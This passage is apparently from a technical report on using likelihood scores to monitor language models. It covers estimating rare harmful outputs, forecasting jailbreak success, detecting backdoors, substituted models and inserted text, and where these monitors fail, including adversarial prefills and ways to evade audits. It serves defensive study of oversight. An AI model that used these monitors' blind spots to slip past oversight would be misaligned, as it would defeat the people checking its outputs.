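To detect a habit, an operator needs a scoring model that does not share it. One candidate is an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before some stage of training. Another is the base model. If $p$ is the current model and $b$ the earlier one, the average log-ratio over the current model's own replies is the divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{b(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,b)$$

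The divergence includes harmless changes as well as harmful ones. In this invented example, later training has had three effects:

| Change | Probability under $b$ | Probability under $p$ | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply to a certain prompt | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 13.8 |
| Replies open with "Certainly" | 0.01 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Slightly different wording over 1,000 tokens | – | – | 50 |

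The harmful habit, which added 0.01 nats under the model's own scoring, now adds 13.8 nats. But a change of wording worth 0.05 nats per token would push ordinary replies past 13.8 nats after about 280 tokens. Ville's inequality does not limit these false alarms, because it applies only to text that comes from $b$, and every reply comes from $p$. The operator has to set the threshold from the new model's ordinary replies. If the harmful choice falls on a few tokens, a short window will work better than the total. A habit that the earlier model already had does not show up.

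For unlucky samples, the useful signal has the opposite sign. Dorman and colleagues note that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs, which later training makes improbable. If the base model gives a harmful reply with probability 0.3 and the assistant does so with probability 0.000001, such a reply is 300,000 times more likely under the base model.

An alarm on a high $b/p$ does have Ville's guarantee, because the replies come from $p$. A threshold of 300,000 would flag at most about 33 replies a day out of ten million. If every reply had the same one-in-a-million chance of harm, and the first token determined whether it was harmful, about ten of those 33 would be harmful. That is far better than the 56,000 false alarms from single-token surprisal, as long as the base model makes the harmful reply likely and the operator has the exact probabilities used for sampling.

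Angell and colleagues built a more specific alternative than a base model. They averaged a model's activations over harmful examples and over harmless ones, took the difference, and added it to the activations while the model ran. This technique, activation steering, makes the model comply with harmful requests much more often. The likelihood ratio between the steered model and the original is the kind of statistic that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives the most powerful test against a specified alternative.

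Angell and colleagues used the ratio to estimate probabilities and did not test it as an alarm. A proper test would train a backdoor or reward hacking into one copy of a model and give another copy harmless further training. If comparison with the earlier checkpoint could not separate the two copies' replies at a low false-positive rate, the ratio would be measuring little more than retraining.

### Estimating an event before it happens

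Scoring a transcript concerns a reply that already exists. An operator may also want to know how often a harmful reply will occur, before it has occurred even once. Angell and colleagues do this by importance sampling, which draws replies from the unsafe version $q$ and corrects for the change of source:

$$P(E \mid x) = \mathrm{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}_E(y)\right]$$

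The last factor is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version with probability 0.5. In 500 samples from the original, the operator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 would be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. Their weights would sum to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's probability of a harmful reply.

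The steered model must stay close to the original, or a few samples will have huge weights and dominate the estimate. The researchers searched for the best steering strength for this reason. They could also blend the two models' probabilities, or use the steered model to generate only the first tokens and the original to generate the rest. The estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. Steering requires access to the model's internal activations, so outside auditors of closed models can't use this method.

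Wu and Hilton average over inputs instead of replies. They estimate the share of random inputs that make a deterministic model output a target token, a task they call low-probability estimation. They tested four methods on models with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random input and 256 target tokens for each combination of model and input type. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few to expect most target tokens to appear even once. To find the true shares, they ran the model about 4.3 billion times per combination.

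Two of the methods use importance sampling. One samples an input token more often if it tends to raise the target's score, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

The other two methods do not need to find an input that triggers the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and estimates the target's probability from the tail. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's final activations for each input into a part that points towards the target and a remainder. It then combines each first part with every remainder, which turns 65,000 real samples into more than 4 billion synthetic ones, and counts how many would produce the target.

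Both importance-sampling methods had lower errors than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than fitting a bell curve. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than guessing one constant for all targets. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the one that treats token positions separately worked better in the smaller models, and the one that uses a random walk worked better in the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

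Wu and Hilton still prefer to develop methods that don't require finding an input that triggers the behaviour, because the search for one can fail completely. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in the same way, by finding the internal features that would cause one and multiplying their probabilities. If a catastrophe needed 20 independent features, each active on 1% of inputs, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰.

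### Doubts about low-probability estimation

Multiplying the probabilities of several features gives their joint probability only if the features are independent. *Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three appear together in 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 per 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on users, so studying the model's internals may not reveal it.

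The essay also describes a trigger that no test distribution can usefully cover. A model could behave well until its input contained the prime factors of a number that no present computer can factorise. Any distribution a tester writes today would give the right factors a negligible probability, so even a perfect estimate of the probability of misbehaviour would be negligible. The method built on independence also does worse than importance sampling, which is a more basic problem and the biggest one the essay raises. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this too, and Hilton reports that the team has since moved to theory about simpler networks with random weights.

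Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question how Wu and Hilton compared the methods. The original measure of error, for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The loss used to score the estimates is infinite when an estimate is zero, and the importance-sampling methods often return zero for the rarest targets because they find no input that produces them. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by fitting a curve that adjusts each method's estimates before scoring. Fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in deployment.

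The measure also penalises underestimates more heavily, scoring a tenfold underestimate 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate 1.4. Parulekar and Liu replaced it with a family of measures that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how heavily to penalise each kind of error. They also added their own estimator, which works on activations and approaches the rare event in stages. For example, if there are six stages and a tenth of the samples that reach each one pass it, the estimate is one in a million.

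When the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were roughly equal, the new estimator beat all the others on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, quadratic logit decomposition did better than the new estimator because it tends to overestimate. An operator who fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it for the same reason. But the new estimator makes an independence assumption too, and the tests used the same very small models and single-token events, so they provide little evidence about long harmful replies from a commercial chatbot.

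### Forecasting from a small test

An operator who can test 1,000 queries may need to know what will happen in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each tested query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the behaviour. It uses these probabilities to forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries, $n$.

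Their method assumes that the surprisal of the behaviour, for the worst query among $n$, falls as a power of $n$:

$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants $C$ and $k$ come from a straight line fitted to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, on suitably transformed scales. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect this pattern for many distributions. In an invented case where each tenfold increase in queries lowers the surprisal by a quarter, the forecast runs as follows:

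| Queries | Surprisal of the behaviour, worst query (nats) | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 12.0 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 9.0 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | 6.8 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.8 | 2.2% |

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on queries designed to extract instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from Claude models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to extract the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries' scores was too low in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

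Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions. The model can compute this in a single pass, but it leaves out every other wording. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled replies and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 0.5. Angell and colleagues offer their importance-sampling estimates as a better input for such forecasts. They tested this by splitting 7,725 rewordings at random, so nearly every "unseen" query was a rewording of one already in the evaluation set.

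The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same source as the tested ones. Attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not test this case. They propose repeating the forecast during deployment and using the highest elicitation probability so far as a running measure of danger. Such a monitor would score harmful sentences that the model has not written, so it could flag a dangerous prompt even when the model refused. It would need a list of sentences to check and would miss any harm not on the list.

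## Can likelihood show that the wrong model or altered text is being served?

When a provider sells access to a named model, anyone with that model's weights and settings can test whether it produced the text by computing the probability of every possible next token. Text that departs from those probabilities came from something else. The cause could be a cheaper model, a software fault, inserted text or quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save money. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Likelihood is better suited to this problem than to finding harmful or wrong text, because the operator is looking for departures from the model's distribution.

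### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Customers rarely have the weights of a commercial model, but they can check whether the model has changed since an earlier date. Log-probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, works as follows:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" ten times. Each time, request one token of output and the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates (providers return between 5 and 20).
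2. Average each candidate's log-probability over the ten replies. If a reply's list omits a candidate, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
3. Repeat this later and compute the average absolute difference between the old and new averages.
4. Shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups of ten, many times, and recompute the difference for each shuffle. The share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

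With $n$ candidate tokens and averages $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ from the two dates, the statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|.$$

Suppose three candidates average −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 at first and −0.53, −1.52 and −2.34 later. The differences are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.04, so their mean, $S$, is 0.05. If only one shuffle in 1,000 gives an $S$ that large, the model has probably changed.

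The shuffling is needed because a busy server gives identical requests slightly different log-probabilities, depending partly on which other requests it is processing. The shuffled groups contain the same noise, so a difference counts only if it is larger than what the noise would usually produce.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, to measure how small a change each method can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, removing weights or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared tracking with two earlier kinds of audit. The costs are for hourly tests at the prices of GPT-4.1:

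| Method | AUROC | Input and output tokens per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

Tracking detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods performed poorly on LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. Tracking and the algebra questions differ much more clearly in cost than in accuracy, because their confidence intervals for accuracy overlap.

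The researchers also tracked 189 commercial endpoints (each a model served by one provider) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change, so the false-positive rate in the field is unknown. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log-probabilities.

Tracking scores one position, regardless of which token the model picks, so it does not compute a total over the whole sequence. One position is often enough because most changes to the weights shift the probabilities at every position. Lengthening the prompt from about 1.5 tokens to 33 raised the AUROC by only about 0.01.

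Longer outputs could reveal changes that don't affect the first token, such as a stronger tendency to end replies early. They would also provide evidence about individual replies. If a provider sends one request in ten to another model, the average log-probabilities shift by only about a tenth of the difference between the two models, and tracking can't show which replies came from the substitute. A provider could also recognise the prompt "x" and answer it with the original model.

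### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use only the text that an endpoint returns. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of replies to a prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. If $k$ is this count, $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the trusted copy $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ are replies from the endpoint $Q$, the distance for that prompt is

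$$\mathrm{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathrm{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathrm{E}[k(y,z)].$$

The measure is zero if the two distributions are the same, and positive if replies match others from their own source more often than they match replies from the other source.

The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised and watermarked models, at a false-positive rate of 5%. It used 25 prompts and ten replies of up to 50 tokens to each, or at most 12,500 tokens from the endpoint. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports worse results. Detection rates were below 20% for quantised versions of smaller models, and about 5% when a fifth of the replies came from a substitute model, which is no better than flagging endpoints at random.

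A much cheaper test uses prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the most likely token, so a tiny change to the weights can turn an even mixture of two answers into the same answer every time. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) find such prompts by trying many short ones three times each. They then sample five of the tied prompts 50 times for reference, and three times at each later check.

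This test had an AUROC of 0.90 on an extended version of TinyChange and 0.87 for a single fine-tuning step. Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the test found eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, a switch from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to another with 14 billion. Like tracking, the test uses only the first token.

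### Scoring whole replies

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score whole replies to detect providers that send some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model but only the text of the replies. Each reply gets a score based on its excess surprisal under the claimed model:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t v_t}}$$

As before, $s_t$ is surprisal, $H_t$ is next-token entropy and $v_t$ is the variance of the surprisal. Mudireddy and colleagues made the same comparison between texts from different sources.

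Auditing is difficult because honest providers serve the same model with different settings, often without documenting them. They may change the temperature, penalise repeated words or add a system prompt. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the auditor generates replies from the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings and uses the combination that produces the most high scores. In one setup, an audit of 200 replies raised an alarm only if at least eight scored above 3.

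On 26 honest endpoints, the false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers then mixed in real replies from substitute models. With 200 requests, 10% of them diverted, the detection rates were:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Replies up to 30 tokens | Replies up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
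| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from a third party | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

Counting replies with high raw surprisal detected at most 13% of the main substitutions. Excess surprisal at a fixed temperature failed completely in three of the four setups, so adjusting the temperature mattered as much as subtracting the entropy. Using only the 20 most likely tokens at each position reduced one detection rate from 69% to 8%, because much of the evidence lies in tokens to which the claimed model assigns very low probability. Many providers that return log-probabilities return them for at most 20 tokens per position.

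Longer replies usually made detection easier, but the previous release of Qwen could no longer be detected in long replies when its own developer served it. The same release was detectable when a third party served it, so the serving settings probably matter as well as the weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another text-only audit, which also estimates the fraction of traffic a provider reroutes.

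### Recomputing the random choices

A verifier who knows how the software made its random choices can test each token much more strictly. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same weights, settings and seed can work out which token the system should have chosen.

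Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly in correctly configured systems. When a token does not match, their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far it fell short of the expected choice:

$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_c + T g_c)$$

Here $v$ is the token the verifier expected and $c$ is the one the provider returned. $\ell$ is the model's score for a token before conversion to a probability, $g$ is the noise, and $T$ is the temperature. If the tokens match, $\delta$ is zero. Small differences in arithmetic between machines usually cause mismatches only when two tokens are nearly tied, so mismatches from an honest provider tend to have small values of $\delta$.

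Averaging $\delta$ over many tokens gave these AUROCs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested:

| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored attention data quantised to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

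Mean surprisal, which needs no seed, took roughly five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantisation. A dishonest provider could also defeat it by adjusting a quantised model's temperature until its mean surprisal matched the original's. This reduced detection by mean surprisal almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. But mean surprisal was better at detecting the small temperature change in the table.

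Karvonen and colleagues also tested a method that compares compressed copies of the model's internal activations. It detected 4-bit quantisation from just two tokens. But matching activations show only that the provider ran the text through the right model. The provider could have produced the text some other way and computed the activations afterwards.

### Text the model did not write

Words in the model's turn may come from someone else. Some services let a developer write the opening of a reply for the model to continue, and an attacker can use the same feature to start a harmful answer. An intermediary between the model and the user can also alter a finished reply.

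Like the drifts discussed earlier, inserted text becomes easier to detect as it gets longer. If its excess surprisal averages $\delta$ nats per token, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected total reaches three standard deviations after $m$ tokens, where

$$m = \left(\frac{3\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With the standard deviation of 1.2 nats per token from earlier examples:

| Excess per inserted token (nats) | Tokens needed |
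|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 52 |
| 0.2 | 324 |
| 0.05 | 5,184 |

These figures assume that the monitor scores exactly the inserted text. A short insertion, like any other burst, is harder to detect from the total likelihood of a long reply.

Mei and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since a substituted reply is in effect one long insertion. When a smaller model from the same family answered 5% of requests to Gemma-4-31B, the detection rate was 29% with short replies and 95% with long ones. The long replies were also generated with different sampling settings, so length may not explain the whole increase.

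Some short insertions can't be detected reliably at a low false-positive rate, whatever statistic is used. If the model would write the inserted words itself in 5% of replies to a prompt, an alarm that always flags them must also flag 5% of unaltered replies to that prompt. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, a test that reads only the text can't reliably flag any insertion with a total surprisal below 13.8 nats.

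Heavily constrained replies often fall below this limit. Suppose a model has to answer "approve" or "reject" and gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Someone who changes "approve" to "reject" reverses the decision, but the new answer has a surprisal of 1.2 nats, only 0.6 nats above the entropy.

The text a model writes after an insertion doesn't, on average, add to the signal. Suppose an attacker starts a reply with "Sure" where the model would have done so only once in 1,000 times. This adds 6.9 nats to the reply's total surprisal. If the model then writes 1,000 tokens of harmful instructions, their expected excess surprisal is zero, because the model sampled them itself given that opening. The 6.9 nats are less than a fifth of the total's standard deviation.

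A verifier that knows the seed can compare the text with the model's actual choices instead of its probabilities. It would even catch the repeated "Tuesday" from the earlier example, because the recomputed choice would differ nine times out of ten. In the wrong-seed experiment, the texts came from the right model with the right settings, so likelihood alone could not distinguish them, but Token-DiFR reached an AUROC of 0.87 after 10 tokens and 0.98 after 30.

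Isolated changes are harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that picked one of the two likeliest tokens at random at 1% of positions. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average of $\delta$ did not detect the fault. A version that counted only the most extreme values detected it with 10,000 tokens, about 100 of which the fault had chosen. Neither experiment used text written to deceive the verifier, and a single altered word could still look like a mismatch from honest serving.

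### A correct match and a bad model

All these tests compare a service with a reference, and the reference may itself behave badly. If a model has a backdoor or tends to invent refund policies, a provider that serves it faithfully will pass. Tracking is also limited because its reference is whatever the endpoint served on the first day.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the service is worse. One endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and Mei and colleagues' audit flagged it in 79% of tests with short replies and 99% of tests with long ones. In Gao and colleagues' audit of 31 endpoints, 11 failed, but differences in coding accuracy explained only about 39% of the variation in distance between distributions. Karvonen and colleagues found that two providers of Llama 3.1 8B diverged from the reference, probably in large part because they used an older conversation format. An operator has to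 test the model's behavior to find out whether such a difference matters.

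## What does it take to run a likelihood monitor?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can read every token's probability, but one that uses a model through an API gets only what the provider returns. OpenAI and Google return less for some of their newest models than they did for older ones.

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why newer models no longer returned them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). A reply, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that this was intentional for all 3.X models.

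OpenAI's *Create a model response* reference page lists an option for log-probabilities of the assistant's text but none for input tokens, and reasoning tokens are returned only in encrypted form. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns no log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Customers also can't set its temperature.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities without returning an error, so a monitor built on it has to check that the responses contain them.

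Operators who run open models have far more access. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, can return log-probabilities for both outputs and prompts. OpenAI doesn't offer them for prompts, according to Heiervang Technologies, which catalogues differences between such interfaces.

| Service | Output tokens | Input tokens | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | No | No |
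| Some GPT-5 models, with reasoning switched off | Yes | No | None written |
| Gemini 3.X | No | No | No |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | No | No |
| Open model on vLLM | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row is based on users' reports. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, one user reports getting log-probabilities from those models for ordinary text but an empty list when the reply had to follow a fixed data format.

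A customer of a closed model can score the model's text with an open model, but guarantees that assume the text was sampled from the scoring model then don't apply. Hidden reasoning makes the mismatch worse. If a travel assistant compares 50 hotels in its hidden reasoning and chooses one, it might then name that hotel with probability 0.99, a surprisal of 0.01 nats. A scoring model given only the request might assign all 50 the same probability, which makes the surprisal 3.9 nats.

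### The cost of scoring a prompt

Before writing a reply, a server runs the whole prompt through the network and stores intermediate results to reuse when generating later tokens. This step is called prefill. The output layer, the last part of the network, converts the vector at a position into a score for every vocabulary entry. The server needs those scores only at the prompt's final position to start the reply, so it can skip the output layer everywhere else. Computing the prompt's likelihood, however, requires running the output layer at every position.

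For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the output layer has about 524 million weights. If the other layers have 7 billion, using the output layer at every position adds about 7.5% to the multiplications in prefill. Storing all the scores would be a bigger problem, because a 10,000-token prompt produces about 5 gigabytes of them at four bytes each. The server can avoid this by processing a few hundred positions at a time and keeping only the surprisal and entropy for each position.

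Caching can matter more than either. Servers usually keep the prefill results for text that many requests share, such as a system prompt or the earlier turns of a conversation. *Differences from V0*, a copy of vLLM's user guide, explains that vLLM does not cache prompt log-probabilities, so a request for them makes it ignore the prefill cache and recompute the whole prompt.

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools. If its transcript grows by 1,000 tokens with each of 50 requests, a server with caching processes 50,000 tokens in total. If every request includes prompt log-probabilities, the server reprocesses the whole transcript each time, for a total of 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens, about 25 times as many. Scoring the finished transcript once would add only 50,000 tokens, but the alarm would come too late to stop the agent.

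### Which distribution to score with

By default, vLLM returns log-probabilities computed before it applies temperature and repetition penalties. The "processed_logprobs" setting returns them after these adjustments. The difference is easy to overlook. *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes engineers who ran into a problem after moving a reinforcement-learning system to a new version of vLLM and at first suspected their training objective. One cause was that the default log-probabilities did not match the distribution the sampler used.

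At a position where the raw probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, common settings have these effects:

| Setting | Probabilities actually sampled | Entropy of that distribution | Average excess surprisal, raw scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.59 | −0.21 |
| Keep the two likeliest tokens | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Greedy decoding | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.39 |

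Scoring with the sampled distribution brings the average excess back to zero for every row.

Under greedy decoding, the sampled distribution has zero entropy. The most likely token has a surprisal of zero and any other token has infinite surprisal, so the monitor can only check for exact matches. Truncated sampling has a milder version of this problem, since any token outside the permitted set has infinite surprisal.

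Constrained formats also change the distribution. If the software accepts only "approve" or "reject", and the model gives them raw probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, "approve" has a raw surprisal of 3.9 nats. After rescaling, its probability is two thirds and its surprisal is 0.4 nats. Brackets and field names that the format forces have zero surprisal after rescaling, however low their raw probability.

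Whether to use raw probabilities or the sampled distribution depends on what the operator is monitoring. To check whether the serving software produced a reply, the operator needs the distribution the sampler used. Raw probabilities are more useful for detecting wrong answers, because they still show the model's uncertainty under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. They are also the natural choice for user messages, which never passed through the sampler.

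### Numerical noise and alternative tokenisations

The random noise that a busy server adds to log-probabilities mostly cancels over a long text. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 nats per token and is independent between tokens, the total over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats. But a consistent difference of 0.01 nats per token, such as one between two kinds of hardware, adds up to 100 nats over the same length, nearly as much as the 120-nat standard deviation in the running example.

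Exact-match scoring is much more fragile. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of recomputed tokens matched the originals. But even at a 1% mismatch rate, a 1,000-token reply would contain about ten mismatches, and a single one would make its total surprisal infinite. Capping each token's surprisal avoids this, but the expected score is then no longer exactly zero.

The same string can also correspond to several token sequences. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cab", which can be tokenised in four ways with a vocabulary of "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". The string's true probability is the sum of the probabilities of these sequences, but the standard practice is to score only the tokeniser's default sequence.

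To measure how much this leaves out, they estimated the full sum for GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. They drew 30 tokenisations of each text from a distribution based on the model's own probabilities and corrected for how likely each draw was. The log-loss fell by less than 0.5% in half of the 16 combinations of model and text type. The largest reduction was 2.0%, for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM, the reduction was 0.1% on French, 1.0% on Urdu and 1.3% on Basque.

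For a reply with a log-loss of 500 nats, these effects amount to between 0.5 and 10 nats, well below the standard deviation of 38 nats. They grow in proportion to length, but setting the threshold on similar text corrects for most of the effect. Both models are old and small, so the percentages may differ for current models.

A monitor that stores a reply as text and tokenises it again may score different tokens from the ones the model generated. For example, the model may generate "c" and then "ab", but the tokeniser may encode the text as the single token "cab". Saving the original token IDs prevents this error.

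### What to leave out of an agent's transcript

Most of an agent's transcript may come from elsewhere. In this invented example, the excess surprisal of tool results varies between sources by 0.5 nats per token, because the scoring model predicts some websites and databases much better than others:

| Part | Tokens | Standard deviation of its total excess (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results and retrieved documents | 17,000 | 8,500 |
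| The model's own text and tool calls | 1,500 | 46 |

A drift of 0.2 nats per token in the model's own text adds 300 nats. That is 6.5 standard deviations of the model's part but only 0.04 of the whole transcript's total. The operator therefore needs a mask, $m_t$, which is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for all others:

$$M = \sum_t m_t\,(s_t - H_t)$$

The mask removes tokens from the sum but not from the context, because the model's replies to tool results will look improbable if the scoring model can't see those results. For text that the model sampled, the expected value of $M$ stays at zero as long as the mask for each position is fixed before the token is drawn. A mask based on who wrote each token meets this condition, but a rule that drops tokens because of what they turn out to be, such as rare names, does not.

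Text that the model copies is harder to handle, because the model did write it. Suppose a reply has 1,000 tokens quoted from a document, with a mean surprisal of 0.01 nats, and 500 original tokens with a mean of 0.9. The overall mean is 0.31, below the ordinary 0.5, even though the original part is far above it. An operator can search for long runs of tokens that already appeared in the context and score the rest separately. Because this rule removes text based on the tokens themselves, the operator has to set the threshold using ordinary transcripts with copied passages removed in the same way.

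Tool results still deserve a score of their own, like the emails in Shi and colleagues' experiments, since they can contain injected instructions.

The monitor must also score each reply using the same context the model had. OpenAI made background compaction the default in its service for agents in October 2026. Compaction shortens the earlier part of a long conversation, so a monitor that scores later replies against the full original would be using text the model could no longer read.

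### Calibrating by language, task and length

A single threshold for all traffic makes detection uneven as well as false alarms. Assume that mean surprisal is normally distributed within each of three groups, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, and that an anomaly adds 0.3 nats. A shared threshold of 0.794 nats gives an overall false-positive rate of 1%:

| Group | Share of traffic | Ordinary mean surprisal | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
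|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 80% | 0.5 | 0.16% | 52% |
| Code | 15% | 0.3 | Below 0.001% | 3% |
| Finnish chat | 5% | 0.7 | 17% | 98% |

With a single threshold, one in six ordinary Finnish conversations triggers the alarm, while the monitor misses nearly all anomalies in code. Setting a separate threshold for each group gives every group a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 75%, without changing the overall false-positive rate. Subtracting entropy would narrow the gaps between groups but might not close them, because a model can be worse at predicting one language than its entropy suggests.

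Length needs the same treatment, because mean excess surprisal varies more among short replies. In the running example, a threshold on the mean that flags 1% of 1,000-token replies flags 23% of 100-token replies and almost no 10,000-token replies. Dividing each reply's total excess by the standard deviation expected at its length largely corrects this.

Setting a separate threshold for each group of transcripts takes a lot of data. Three languages, four tasks and three length bands make 36 groups. By Hyndman and Frazier's rule of thumb, these need 36,000 ordinary transcripts in total at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 3.6 million at 0.01%. It takes less data to fit a model that predicts the ordinary score from language, task and length, and to set one threshold on the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

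An operator also has to recalibrate after each model update, because any update can shift ordinary scores. OpenAI, for example, updated the model behind the API name "chat-latest" at least four times between June and November 2026.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Even a well-calibrated monitor faces very unfavourable numbers when harm is rare. Take 10 million transcripts a day, of which 100 are harmful. If reviewing a flag takes five minutes, two possible thresholds compare as follows:

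| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are harmful | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 80 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 8,300 hours |
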